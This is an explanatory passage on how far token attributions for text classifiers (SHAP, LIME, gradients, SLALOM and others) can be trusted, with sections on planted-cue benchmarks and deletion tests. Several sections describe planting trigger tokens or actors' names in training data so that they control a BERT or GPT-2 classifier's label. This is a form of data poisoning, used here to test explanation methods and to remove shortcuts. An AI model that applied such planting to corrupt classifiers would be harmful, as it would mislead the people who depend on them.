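For these tests, Leemann and colleagues generated artificial reviews from ten words with fixed weights between −1.5 and 1.5, so that the true log odds of a review were exactly the sum of its word weights. They trained BERT, its smaller relative DistilBERT and GPT-2 on these reviews, then tested them on texts that repeated the word "perfect". The true log odds rise in a straight line with each copy, but the models' log odds stayed almost constant, and adding layers didn't help. Simpler networks without attention, trained on the same data, followed the line fairly well. The training texts were random mixtures of about 15 words, so long runs of one word were unfamiliar to every model.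 The tests show what these transformers learned, and they may be capable of learning a better fit.

In one example, a four-layer BERT model gave both "perfect" and "perfect perfect" log odds of 2.5, so an additive model would have to give "perfect" a weight of zero as the second word. BERT gave "worst" log odds of −2.6. The additive model would then have to give "worst perfect" −2.6 as well, but BERT gave it 0.0, about halfway between the scores of the two words.

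### What remains true of Shapley values

Shapley values are still well defined for such a model, and they add up to the difference between the full text's score and the score with every word hidden. But they don't predict the score after someone removes several words. Suppose a classifier gives any number of copies of "perfect" a score of 2.5 and an empty text a score of 0. In a text with five copies, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.5. Subtracting four of these values gives a predicted score of 0.5 after four deletions, but the real score would still be 2.5. The message about a street and a school led to the same error with two words. Given the proof, the error seems to come from the way transformers combine words rather than from a peculiarity of invented classifiers.

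Leemann and colleagues also computed SHAP values for their repeated texts. Each copy of "perfect" had a true weight of 1.5 in the data, but its attribution in BERT and GPT-2 was higher than that in short texts and lower in long ones. These scores could mislead someone who explains a model to learn a rule in the data. They may still describe the models accurately, because the models had not learned the rule.

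The proof is also more relevant to deleting words than to masking them, because it compares texts of different lengths and masking keeps the length constant. At a constant length, a transformer that gives every token equal attention can compute an exact sum, since its average is the sum divided by a fixed number. SHAP's text tool masks by default when it explains BERT, so the proof doesn't rule out that a sum fits well there, though nothing guarantees that it does.

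### SLALOM: two scores for each token

As an alternative, Leemann and colleagues propose SLALOM, which describes a classifier with a formula closer to attention. Each token gets a value v and an importance s, and the log odds are a weighted average of the values:

F(t) = α₁v(t₁) + … + αₙv(tₙ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

A token's value is the score of a text containing only that token. Its importance determines how much it counts when other tokens are present. Suppose "school" has a value of 2 and an importance of 1, while "hello" has a value of −1 and an importance of 0. In "hello school", the weight of "school" is e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, so the score is 0.73 × 2 − 0.27 × 1 = 1.19. A second "hello" lowers the weight of "school" to about 0.58 and the score to about 0.73. The first "hello" lowers the score by 0.81 and the second by only 0.46. A fixed weight for "hello" could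 not produce both drops.

In one real film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance. On its own it would raise the score, but almost any other word overrides it. A single attribution close to zero would not distinguish such a word from a neutral one.

Leemann and colleagues prove that transformers can represent SLALOM exactly, and that 2m − 1 runs are enough to recover both scores for all m tokens in the vocabulary if the classifier follows the formula. They also tested it on classifiers of film and restaurant reviews, removing up to ten random tokens from a text and using each method's scores to predict how the output would change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% below that of the next-best method, while LIME, KernelSHAP and another common method had similar errors. Part of the lead over KernelSHAP may come from the fitting procedure, since this version of SLALOM is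 fitted to texts with a few random tokens removed, much like those in the test, while KernelSHAP is also fitted to texts that are almost empty.

SHAP and SLALOM did equally well on average on a benchmark that uses only the ranking of the tokens. Shapley values may therefore be a reasonable guide to which words matter but a poor one to how much the score would change. The review classifiers had only two or six layers, compared with twelve in standard BERT.

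SLALOM gives each token the same two scores, a value and an importance, wherever it appears, so it doesn't cover phrases, as Leemann and colleagues acknowledge. Its output is also a weighted average of the token values, so it can't fall outside their range. SLALOM can describe a classifier that flags any message containing "street" or "school" by giving both words a high value and a high importance, but it can't describe one that requires both words. If that classifier scores each word alone at −3 and the two together at 2, no weighted average of the word values can match it.

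### What a positive or zero attribution reveals

A reviewer may also want to know what would happen if the sender had written something else, such as "gym" instead of "school". Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attributions need not help with questions of this kind. Their theorem applies to every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the baseline. This is the efficiency property of Shapley values, extended to any method.
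- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. (Features here are whatever inputs a model takes, such as words, pixels or columns in a table.)

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user has two competing claims about how the model responds when one feature changes within some range, for example that raising the feature raises the output, or that it lowers it. The user sees only the attributions and applies some rule to decide whether to reject the first claim. The rule's specificity is the probability of keeping the first claim when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second claim is true. Each is measured for the model on which the rule does worst.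 Guessing without looking at the attributions gives a specificity and sensitivity that add up to 1, such as 0.5 each for a coin flip. They prove that for a complete and linear method, no rule gets a total above 1.

The proof works by building models that combine any chosen attribution with any chosen behavior near the input. Suppose a model uses only one feature, which has the value 5, and the baseline is 0. Linearity and completeness together give the other features zero attribution, so this feature must get the whole difference, f(5) − f(0). If f(5) = 2 and f(0) = −1, its attribution is 3, whether the output at 6 is 4, 2 or −1. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the output. If f(0) were 2 instead, the attribution would be zero in all three cases, even though in two of them the output at 6 differs from the output at 5.

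The problem comes from the baseline, which can be far from the input the user cares about. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, which has no baseline, reveals whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in the input. This result is of little use for text, because the smallest possible edit replaces a whole token.

### The theorem's reach for text

The theorem assumes a class of models rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions with the required behaviour, a condition that neural networks easily meet. But the worst model in such a class may be very different from one that a company would train, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that training and data could make attributions more informative than the theorem guarantees.

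They addressed this gap with a proof and a set of experiments. They proved that for a simple family of one-input models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the model's response at x = 1 in 25% to 50% of cases, given a suitable baseline. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. In nearly all of these experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and at finding the features to which the output was most sensitive. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

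The theorem also assumes features that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values. A position in a text can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens, so the theorem seems to cover swapping one word for another. For example, to explain the flag on "What school do you go to", SHAP's text tool runs the classifier on versions with "school" and versions with a mask in its place, but never on one with "gym". Two classifiers could agree on all those versions and still give "What gym do you go to" scores of 3 and −3.

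Masking is different because a word is either visible or hidden, and the hidden state is the baseline. If a text has only one word, completeness makes that word's attribution exactly equal to the change in the score from masking it. With several words, attributions can still mislead about masking because the words interact, as "street" and "school" do.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model directly. They prove a guarantee for a model whose output can change by at most L per unit of change in a feature. To find out whether changes of up to δ can move the output by ε or more, the user tries n random values and reports an effect only on finding one. This never raises a false alarm, and it catches a real effect with a probability of

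1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give about 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for ten features.

Words have no unit of change, so this formula doesn't carry over to text, but the approach does. A reviewer's tool could try twenty replacements for "school" in twenty runs and give an exact answer for those twenty. Changing two words at once, with twenty replacements each, would take 400 runs, and the tool still wouldn't show what untried replacements do.

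### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) makes another criticism, based on logic. It compares Shapley values with sets of features that guarantee a prediction. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, one that stops being sufficient when any member is removed. If either "street" or "school" is enough for a flag, each word is a minimal sufficient set by itself. If the classifier needs both, the only minimal sufficient set contains both. A reviewer could therefore use sufficient sets, but not Shapley values, to distinguish these two classifiers.

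Huang and Marques-Silva found that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature, and can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four features that are each 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0, and the last three features guarantee this whatever the value of the first. The first feature is therefore irrelevant, but it has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others.

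*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) also checks all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four features. In 62% of these functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in about 10% of the roughly one million pairs of function and input, and an irrelevant feature had the largest Shapley value in fewer than 0.2%. We can infer little about language models from these figures because, as the paper acknowledges, exhaustive enumeration doesn't scale beyond a few features.

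Whether such cases are errors depends on what the scores are meant to show. In the four-feature example, the first feature does affect the output once one of the others changes, and Shapley values average over those changes. Sufficient sets concern only which features are enough to guarantee the current prediction. The criticism seems fair when a reviewer takes a dark highlight to mean that the flag depends on that word.

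*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, traces the problem to the value function, which defines the score of a partly hidden input, and not to Shapley's formula. Its example is a model with two features, x₁ and x₂. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on x₂. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone determines the output. When neither feature is known, the average output is 0.75, so revealing x₁ adds 0.25. When x₂ is known, the average is 1.25, so revealing x₁ subtracts 0.25. The two effects cancel, so x₁ gets a SHAP score of 0, while x₂ gets 0.25.

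*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) responds to doubts about how general such examples are by showing that there are arbitrarily many among models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Similar failures occur in models with numerical outputs, even when there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

Létoffé and colleagues' correction sets v(S) to 1 if the visible features guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. However, computing the corrected scores is NP-hard even for some simple logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores are easy to compute. For a text classifier, a guarantee would have to hold for every combination of tokens in the hidden positions. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, three hidden positions allow 27 trillion combinations.

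They also offer a version that takes less computation, which runs SHAP on whether the prediction stays the same instead of on the prediction itself. On six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and their version never did. The trees came from earlier work on such failures, so ordinary SHAP's failure rate here is not typical. Their version does not remove the known problems for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a classifier flags a text. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still calls the usual SHAP scores flawed and presents logic-based scores as the replacement.

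### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

A more recent theorem concerns lists of the most important features, such as the lists of top words that teams make by averaging attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. Stable means that the ranking survives retraining, and complete here means that it orders every pair of features.

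Suppose "street" and "school" nearly always occur together in the training data, so that a classifier can rely on either. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed may then produce one model that relies more on "street" and another that relies more on "school". A faithful ranking of the two words has to reverse between these models, so it can't also be stable across runs. The only way to avoid this conflict is to call the pair a tie, but then the ranking is no longer complete.

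Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets, though most of their evidence comes from tabular data. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. For a fine-tuned text classifier, that would require fine-tuning at least 25 models, and the average would describe the whole group rather than the one model that flagged the message a reviewer is reading.

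## Experiments in which the classifier's real cue is known

With ordinary data, nobody knows which words a fine-tuned classifier relied on, so nobody can check whether an explanation is correct. If one method highlights "street" and another highlights "school", either could be correct, and asking people which word matters only measures plausibility. Researchers therefore insert a token into some of the training texts, make it determine the label, and train the classifier on the result. Once they confirm that the classifier uses this planted cue, a faithful method must rank it at the top.

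### How to plant a cue

Bastings and colleagues turned this idea into a general protocol in 2021. They used three English datasets: single sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They planted three kinds of cue in each dataset, one at a time:

- Single token: the made-up token #0 gives a text the label 0, and #1 gives it the label 1.
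- Token in context: #0 and #1 determine the label only if another made-up token also appears in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The two-token cues imitate a shortcut that earlier researchers had found in BERT. When a film review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", the classifier largely ignores the rest of the text. The "3" alone would not indicate whether the review is positive or negative.

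They made new training examples by copying real texts, inserting the tokens at random positions and assigning the label that the cue prescribed. These copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a classifier could not succeed by reacting to a single token.

Two checks confirm that the classifier uses the cue. First, it must correctly label almost every text in a test set where the cue alone determines the label, and BERT averaged 99.9%. Second, a classifier trained on the original data must do no better than chance on the same test set, since otherwise other words might also predict the label. That classifier scored 50%. BERT's accuracy on the original test data fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

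These checks show that the cue determines the label across the test set, but other words may still slightly affect the score of a particular text. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with cues that always contradicted the text's original label, and got very similar results.

They then scored each attribution method by precision at k and mean rank. Precision at k is the share of a method's k top-ranked tokens that belong to the cue, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. If the cue consists of #0 and #1 and the top two tokens are #0 and "boring", precision is 0.5. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one must go, on average, to find the whole cue. If #1 were in 30th place, the rank would be 30, and a reviewer who looked only at the few darkest words would miss it.

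### Which methods found the cue in BERT

The table shows the precision Bastings and colleagues measured for BERT on the Wikipedia comments, and the range over all nine combinations of dataset and cue.

| Method and settings | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair | Range over all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient (log odds) | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.38–0.45 |
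| Gradient times input | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline, log odds | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47–0.99 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline, probabilities | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28–0.80 |
| LIME, unknown-word token, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.59–1.00 |

The best method was one of the simplest, and some researchers had dismissed it because its scores have no sign. The methods in the first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they reduce each token's 768 gradient values to one score. Taking the length of the gradient vector ranks the cue at the very top, while taking the mean of its values ranks the second token of an ordered pair around 72nd in the Wikipedia comments. Bastings and colleagues think this difference explains why another study from around the same time, which used the mean, found single-token cues only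 12–13% of the time.

The performance of integrated gradients also depended heavily on its settings. For single tokens in the Wikipedia comments, explaining probabilities instead of log odds lowered precision from 0.69 to 0.28. With a baseline of zeros, which the method's inventors suggest for text, integrated gradients did no better than gradient times input. With a padding token as the baseline, precision fell as low as 0.10 in one combination. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 rarely helped.

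LIME almost always found single-token cues when it was fitted to at least 1,000 altered texts, but it often missed part of a two-token cue. It usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with the mask token, perhaps because only the unknown-word token is used in fine-tuning. Deleting the words gave the worst results on average.

Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP. KernelSHAP is close to LIME, and SHAP's text tool uses the mask token by default, so one might expect SHAP to find single tokens and struggle with pairs. That is an extrapolation, and the results for an LSTM, an older kind of network without BERT's attention layers, are a reason to doubt it. In the LSTM, gradient length had a precision of only about 0.5 on the two-token cues. Gradient times input found every single-token cue, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token in context in long film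 reviews. Each result also comes from one trained model and one run. A team that fine-tunes ModernBERT or a decoder would therefore have to plant cues in its own model to know which method works.

### Explanations when there is nothing to learn

A strong planted cue can hide an attribution method's own biases. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for these biases by training BERT and ModernBERT on 20-token sequences with random labels, which left no real cue to find. One dataset contained only full stops and commas, another mixed "table", "the" and full stops, and the last shuffled a set of different punctuation marks. Each dataset had 8,000 training texts, and they trained every model ten times with different random seeds. As expected, the classifiers scored at chance level on new texts.

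Kamp and colleagues then recorded which token ranked highest under six methods: Partition SHAP, LIME, the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and versions of the last two multiplied by the input. If position had no effect, each of the 20 positions would rank highest in about 5% of texts. They measured how far the results departed from this even spread using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

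Every method favoured some positions or tokens over others. In BERT, the distance for positions ranged across datasets from 0.39 to 0.53 for the plain gradient, 0.19 to 0.26 for Partition SHAP and 0.15 to 0.24 for LIME. The highest value, 0.66, came from the plain gradient in ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where it strongly favoured the start of the text. A randomisation test ruled out pure noise for all 36 combinations of model, method and dataset. On average, ModernBERT's explanations favoured particular tokens more than BERT's on all three datasets, but favoured particular positions less on two and equally on the third.

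A review tool that colours the top token darkest would have highlighted a "most important" word, in a fairly consistent position, even though the classifier had learned nothing useful. Two common metrics based on deleting words (covered in the next section) gave every method a score close to zero and did not distinguish the plain gradient from the other methods.

The source of these preferences is less clear. The methods disagreed about the same trained models, so at least some methods must add their own preferences. In their conclusion, Kamp and colleagues expect the bias to come from the method, not the model, which seems too strong. A classifier trained on random labels still computes a score from its input, and it may react more to the first token than to the tenth. If it does, a faithful explanation should favour the first token. The preferences also varied between training runs, which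 suggests that the model contributes to them. For decoders, *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the architecture itself gives some positions more influence on the output, often those at the beginning and end of a text.

Kamp and colleagues also tested classifiers on a task with a real signal, recognising statements about cause and effect. The classifiers scored above 0.98 on a measure that combines precision and recall. Each positive text consisted of three causal sentences, and the dataset included all six orders of each set of three. If one sentence has the strongest signal, it therefore appears equally often in each position, and the token with the highest attribution score should fall equally often in the first, second and third sentences. For BERT, the explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence,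 especially for texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT, they were mostly closer to even, although on positive texts the distance from an even distribution was 0.11 for Partition SHAP, compared with 0.01 for LIME. A clear signal therefore seems to reduce positional bias but not remove it.

In the random-label tests, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it chose was also the furthest from an even spread, for every model and dataset, so discarding the outlier would have removed the method with the strongest position preference. But a majority vote could easily have failed on Bastings and colleagues' two-token cues, where the length of the gradient was right and most alternatives were wrong. Those results may also be consistent with the plain gradient's poor performance in the random-label tests. Kamp and colleagues used a software package's default settings,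 which may reduce the gradient to one number differently, and a strong cue could outweigh a preference that appears when there is no cue.

### Gendered words and actors' names

Real messages do not contain tokens like #0, so other researchers have used ordinary words as cues. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) took 1,610 sentences from summaries of well-known books and wrote male, female and non-binary versions of each. For example, "She loves to spend time with her favorite cat" becomes "He loves to spend time with his favorite cat". A BERT model then classifies each sentence by gender. Since the versions are otherwise the same, only the gendered words carry information about the label, and an explanation counts as correct if it highlights those words.

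Attributions were more often correct when Wilming and colleagues had fine-tuned more of BERT's layers, particularly when they had retrained its embedding layers, which turn tokens into vectors. But their test defines the correct answer from the data alone, whereas Bastings and colleagues also checked what the model used. BERT may have learned from its general training to associate certain jobs or roles with men. If it still uses that association, an attribution that highlights a role word is faithful to the model but counts as an error. Poor scores can therefore reflect a bias in the classifier as well as a fault in the explanation, which is partly what Wilming and colleagues set out to study.

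Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, replaced actors' names in film reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive training reviews and another only in negative ones. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small decoder, to answer "A" for negative and "B" for positive. The names appeared in 72 of about 25,000 training reviews, or 0.3%. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the name of the actor from the negative training reviews replaced the original one, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% with the other actor's name. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the classifier misjudged every review in which the actor and the verdict conflicted. When a name appeared in only 0.1% of reviews, and a fifth of those had the opposite label, accuracy still fell by four percentage points.

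Eshuijs and colleagues then traced the cue through the model. They ran the classifier on a review with the "bad" actor and on the same review with a neutral name. To see which components changed the answer, they copied internal values from one run into the other, one component at a time. Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest effect. (An attention head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer.) The model's first layer seems to add information about the actor to the vector for the name, and the late heads carry this to the final position, where it pushes the answer towards "A". Copying only these components' values from the "bad" actor's run into a run with a neutral name reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews.

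From this, they built an attribution method called Head-based Token Attribution. It selects the heads whose output clearly favours one answer, and gives token i the score

HTAᵢ = Σ Aᵢ × LDᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected heads. Aᵢ is the attention that a head pays to token i from the final position, and LDᵢ is how strongly the information it would copy from that token favours "A" over "B". A name gets a high score only if a head attends to it and its vector already points to an answer.

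The new method and LIME were about equally good at scoring the planted names above neutral ones, and both beat integrated gradients. The new method left a wider gap between the two groups, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off in advance. It also needs only one run of the model, while LIME used 3,000. Eshuijs and colleagues also used the new method for repairs. Switching off the heads it selected cut the average accuracy loss caused by conflicting names from 30 points to 6.

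But they designed the method around the mechanism they had just found in the same task, so the task favored it. They name another weakness that would affect review teams. When a decoder processes a sentence properly, it may store the sentence's meaning in the vector of a later token, such as the final full stop, and the method would then highlight that token. In a milder case from their own examples, the "10" in "4/10" gets a higher score than the "4" because the model can interpret the rating only after processing both numbers.

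### SHAP and a transparent model of biased news

Some datasets come with a known bias, so researchers need not plant one. *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text* (Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers, 2022) examined SHAP on news articles from a collection of 260 outlets. Fact-checkers had rated the outlets, and every article carries its outlet's label, so a classifier can succeed by recognising the outlet, and the paper showed that this happens. A fine-tuned DistilBERT classified 91.3% of test articles correctly when the same outlets appeared in training and testing, but only 75.4% when the outlets were different. Logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word or short phrase, fell from 83.8% to 74.5%.

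The weights of the logistic regression can be read directly, so Bašić and colleagues compared them with SHAP's explanation of the same model. The 50 features with the largest weights included nine names or abbreviations of outlets, among them "breitbart", "cnn" and "tass". Only one of these, "tass", was in SHAP's top 50, where it ranked 30th rather than 3rd. Of the 32 features that appeared only in SHAP's list, 20 were words like "in", "it" and "the" or combinations of them. Bašić and colleagues conclude that SHAP may be unsuitable for text.

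The comparison doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because the two lists measure different things. Bašić and colleagues ranked words by their average SHAP magnitude over all articles, which favours common words, as with "you" and "finna" in the earlier example. An outlet's name can therefore rank below "the" even if it has a large weight and a large SHAP value in the few articles that mention it.

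Both rankings could therefore be right about the model. Bašić and colleagues also found words that counted towards "reliable" in some articles and "unreliable" in others. This can happen in such a model, although they called it impossible, because a word's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value in the article and its average value. The sign therefore changes when the word is rarer than usual. Their results are still a serious warning about lists of top words, because a team that relied on SHAP's list to look for bias would have missed nearly all the outlet names, even though the classifier gave them some of its largest weights.

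Bašić and colleagues had no weights to compare for DistilBERT, so they inspected several dozen explanations by eye. Function words were often prominent, and in one article 10 of the top 20 tokens were punctuation marks. This resembles the preference for particular tokens in the random-label tests, but without a known answer, nobody can tell whether the classifier used the punctuation.

### UNMASK: finding cues and editing them out

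Planted cues test an explanation method. A team that already has a classifier has a different problem, which is to find the cues it learned by itself. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, do this without attributions. Their main example is a task in which BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative, read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. The pipeline works in four steps:

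1. Propose cues. A language model, GPT-4o, reads batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word".
2. Test the correlation. The software runs the code on all 5,000 examples and keeps patterns that are clearly associated with a label, both in one part of the data and in a part it had set aside. From 625 suggestions, this step and the removal of faulty code and duplicates left ten.
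3. Edit the cue out. GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model judges the label without seeing the intended answer.
4. Rerun the classifier. If the probability of the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average, and a statistical test supports the fall, the pipeline counts the cue as confirmed.

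(Before the third step, the software also screens out patterns that don't seem to mislead the classifier in examples where the pattern points to the wrong label.)

The pipeline confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Shared words had the largest effect. When the sentences had more than two words in common, the classifiers were more likely to predict "follows", and removing the overlap lowered that probability by 15 points. Negation in the second sentence made them more likely to predict "contradicts", by about 8 points. Three of the cues that affected BERT had no reliable effect on RoBERTa, although the training data was the same, so a correlation in the data does not reliably show what a particular classifier learned.

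One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, failed the test for both models, even though it had the strongest correlation with its label of all ten cues. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that models don't necessarily rely on a cue that correlates strongly with a label. But removing the cue lowered the probability by about 7 points on average, and only 27 distinct examples were available for the test. They estimate that a test of that size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting such an effect, so the result is better read as inconclusive.

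On a dataset of online comments, the pipeline found ten cues for toxicity and confirmed all of them for both models. The cues included mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, as well as insults like "idiot". For BERT, removing them lowered the probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 percentage points. These figures overstate the effect of each cue alone, because the editor removed all the cues in a comment together. If a comment contained an insult and a religious term, the drop for religion included the effect of deleting the insult. When Ravuru and Srivastava removed one cue at a time and kept the others, every cue except interjections was still confirmed for BERT.

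On film reviews, the pipeline confirmed none of the five cues it could test in one dataset and none of the eight in another. The cues were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", and the average effects were below one point. Each edit has to preserve the label, so "terrible" has to be replaced with another negative expression, and the score stays low. BERT may therefore still use these words. The test shows only that the classifier doesn't depend on that particular list, which is desirable when the words express the sentiment it has to judge.

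### How far the edits can be trusted

This procedure works only if the edits change the cue and nothing else. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits for Ravuru and Srivastava and found that 94 kept the correct label and 98 removed the pattern. In one of their examples, though, the second sentence originally claims that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style, and the edited version uses "cannot" and "unknown" instead. The code classes the negation as removed because its list of negation words lacks "cannot", but the sentence still contains a negation. If BERT reacts to negation in general, this edit understates its reliance on it. The edit also shortens and rewords both sentences, which could change the score for other reasons.

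Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, get cleaner comparisons by generating their own texts. They specify how concepts influence each other, for instance how a job applicant's characteristics affect experience and qualifications, and a language model writes a CV from the resulting values. To change one concept, they set it to a new value, update whatever depends on it, keep every random choice the same and have the language model write the text again. The difference between the classifier's outputs for the two texts is the known answer. They created datasets this way for CV screening, workplace violence prediction and disease detection.

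One study tests explanations based on concepts, such as gender or experience, rather than words. One of its measures is whether an explanation ranks two concepts in the right order of importance. The best methods compared similar texts using a fine-tuned model's embeddings, but they still left a lot of room for improvement. The correct answers are known exactly for the artificial texts, but real CVs are messier, and the relations between their concepts are rarely known.

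### Cues that highlights cannot display

A planted token is easy to find because it is rare, determines the label outright, and sits in one or two places that a highlight can mark. Natural cues are often weaker and spread over many words, so a method that finds #0 may still miss them. In the news experiment, for example, DistilBERT lost 16 points on articles from unfamiliar outlets, while logistic regression lost only 9. This suggests that the larger model had also learned something about each outlet's style, which need not depend on any single word.

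Other cues are relations between words. Suppose a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another by counting shared words. Given "The teacher thanked the student" and "The student thanked the teacher", it would wrongly answer "follows". A perfectly faithful attribution would spread the credit over the shared words. A reader might expect the same from a classifier that had understood both sentences, so the attribution would not reveal the shortcut. The ordered pair has the same problem on a small scale, because a method with perfect precision highlights the same two tokens whichever comes first. Bastings and colleagues chose cues made of tokens partly for this reason, and acknowledge that attributions do not reveal interactions between words.

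Edits can expose some of these cues, as the results for shared words show, but someone has to think of the cue first. UNMASK can only test patterns that a short piece of code can express, which excludes most patterns of style and topic. A reviewer who suspects a particular cue in a flagged message could rewrite the message in a few ways, check that the meaning hasn't changed, and see whether the classifier still flags it.

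## Tests that delete words or retrain the classifier

A planted cue gives researchers a known answer, but they must insert it before training the classifier. For a classifier already in use, the most common test is to remove the words that an explanation ranks highest and run the classifier again. If the classifier relied on those words, its score should fall sharply.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

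Let r be the k words that an explanation ranks highest in a text x, and let x∖r be the text without them. Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to a class, usually the one it predicted for the full text. The two standard measures are

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x∖r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top words are deleted, so a high value supports the explanation. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top words remain. Despite the name, a low sufficiency value is better, because it means those words alone nearly reproduce the prediction.

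The earlier message "Which street, which school?" has log odds of 2 (a probability of 0.88), and the fully masked text has log odds of −3 (a probability of 0.05). One classifier needed either "street" or "school" to flag the message, and the other needed both. SHAP gave each word 2.5 for both classifiers, so a tool that tests only the top word has to pick one of the two at random.

| Classifier | Words tested (k) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
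|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough | 1 | 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 | 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 |
| Either word is enough | 2 | 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83 | 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 |
| Both words are necessary | 1 | 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83 | 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83 |
| Both words are necessary | 2 | 0.88 − 0.05 = 0.83 | 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 |

With k = 1, the measures differ between two classifiers with identical SHAP scores. The explanation is the same in all four rows, and no other ranking of the words would be better, so only the classifier and k cause the differences between rows. A comprehensiveness of 0 therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is bad. The measures make most sense for comparing several explanations of one classifier on the same texts.

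Many researchers test several values of k and average the drops in probability, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Others count how many words they have to remove before the predicted class changes. Some also remove the lowest-ranked words first, which should leave the probability almost unchanged if the explanation is faithful. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) write ten such measures in a common notation and note that the measures often give conflicting results.

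### Scores for fine-tuned classifiers

SHAP usually does well on deletion tests. In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models*, Firmawan and Darnoto (2026) fine-tuned BERT and three related models on film reviews and on tweets, some of which contained hate speech. They compared SHAP with attention scores, which rank tokens by the attention weight from the start marker to each token in the last layer. The table shows the average change in the classifier's confidence, in percentage points, after they masked the five highest-ranked tokens.

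| Model | Film reviews, SHAP | Film reviews, attention | Tweets, SHAP | Tweets, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7 | 28.4 | 33.8 | 21.3 |
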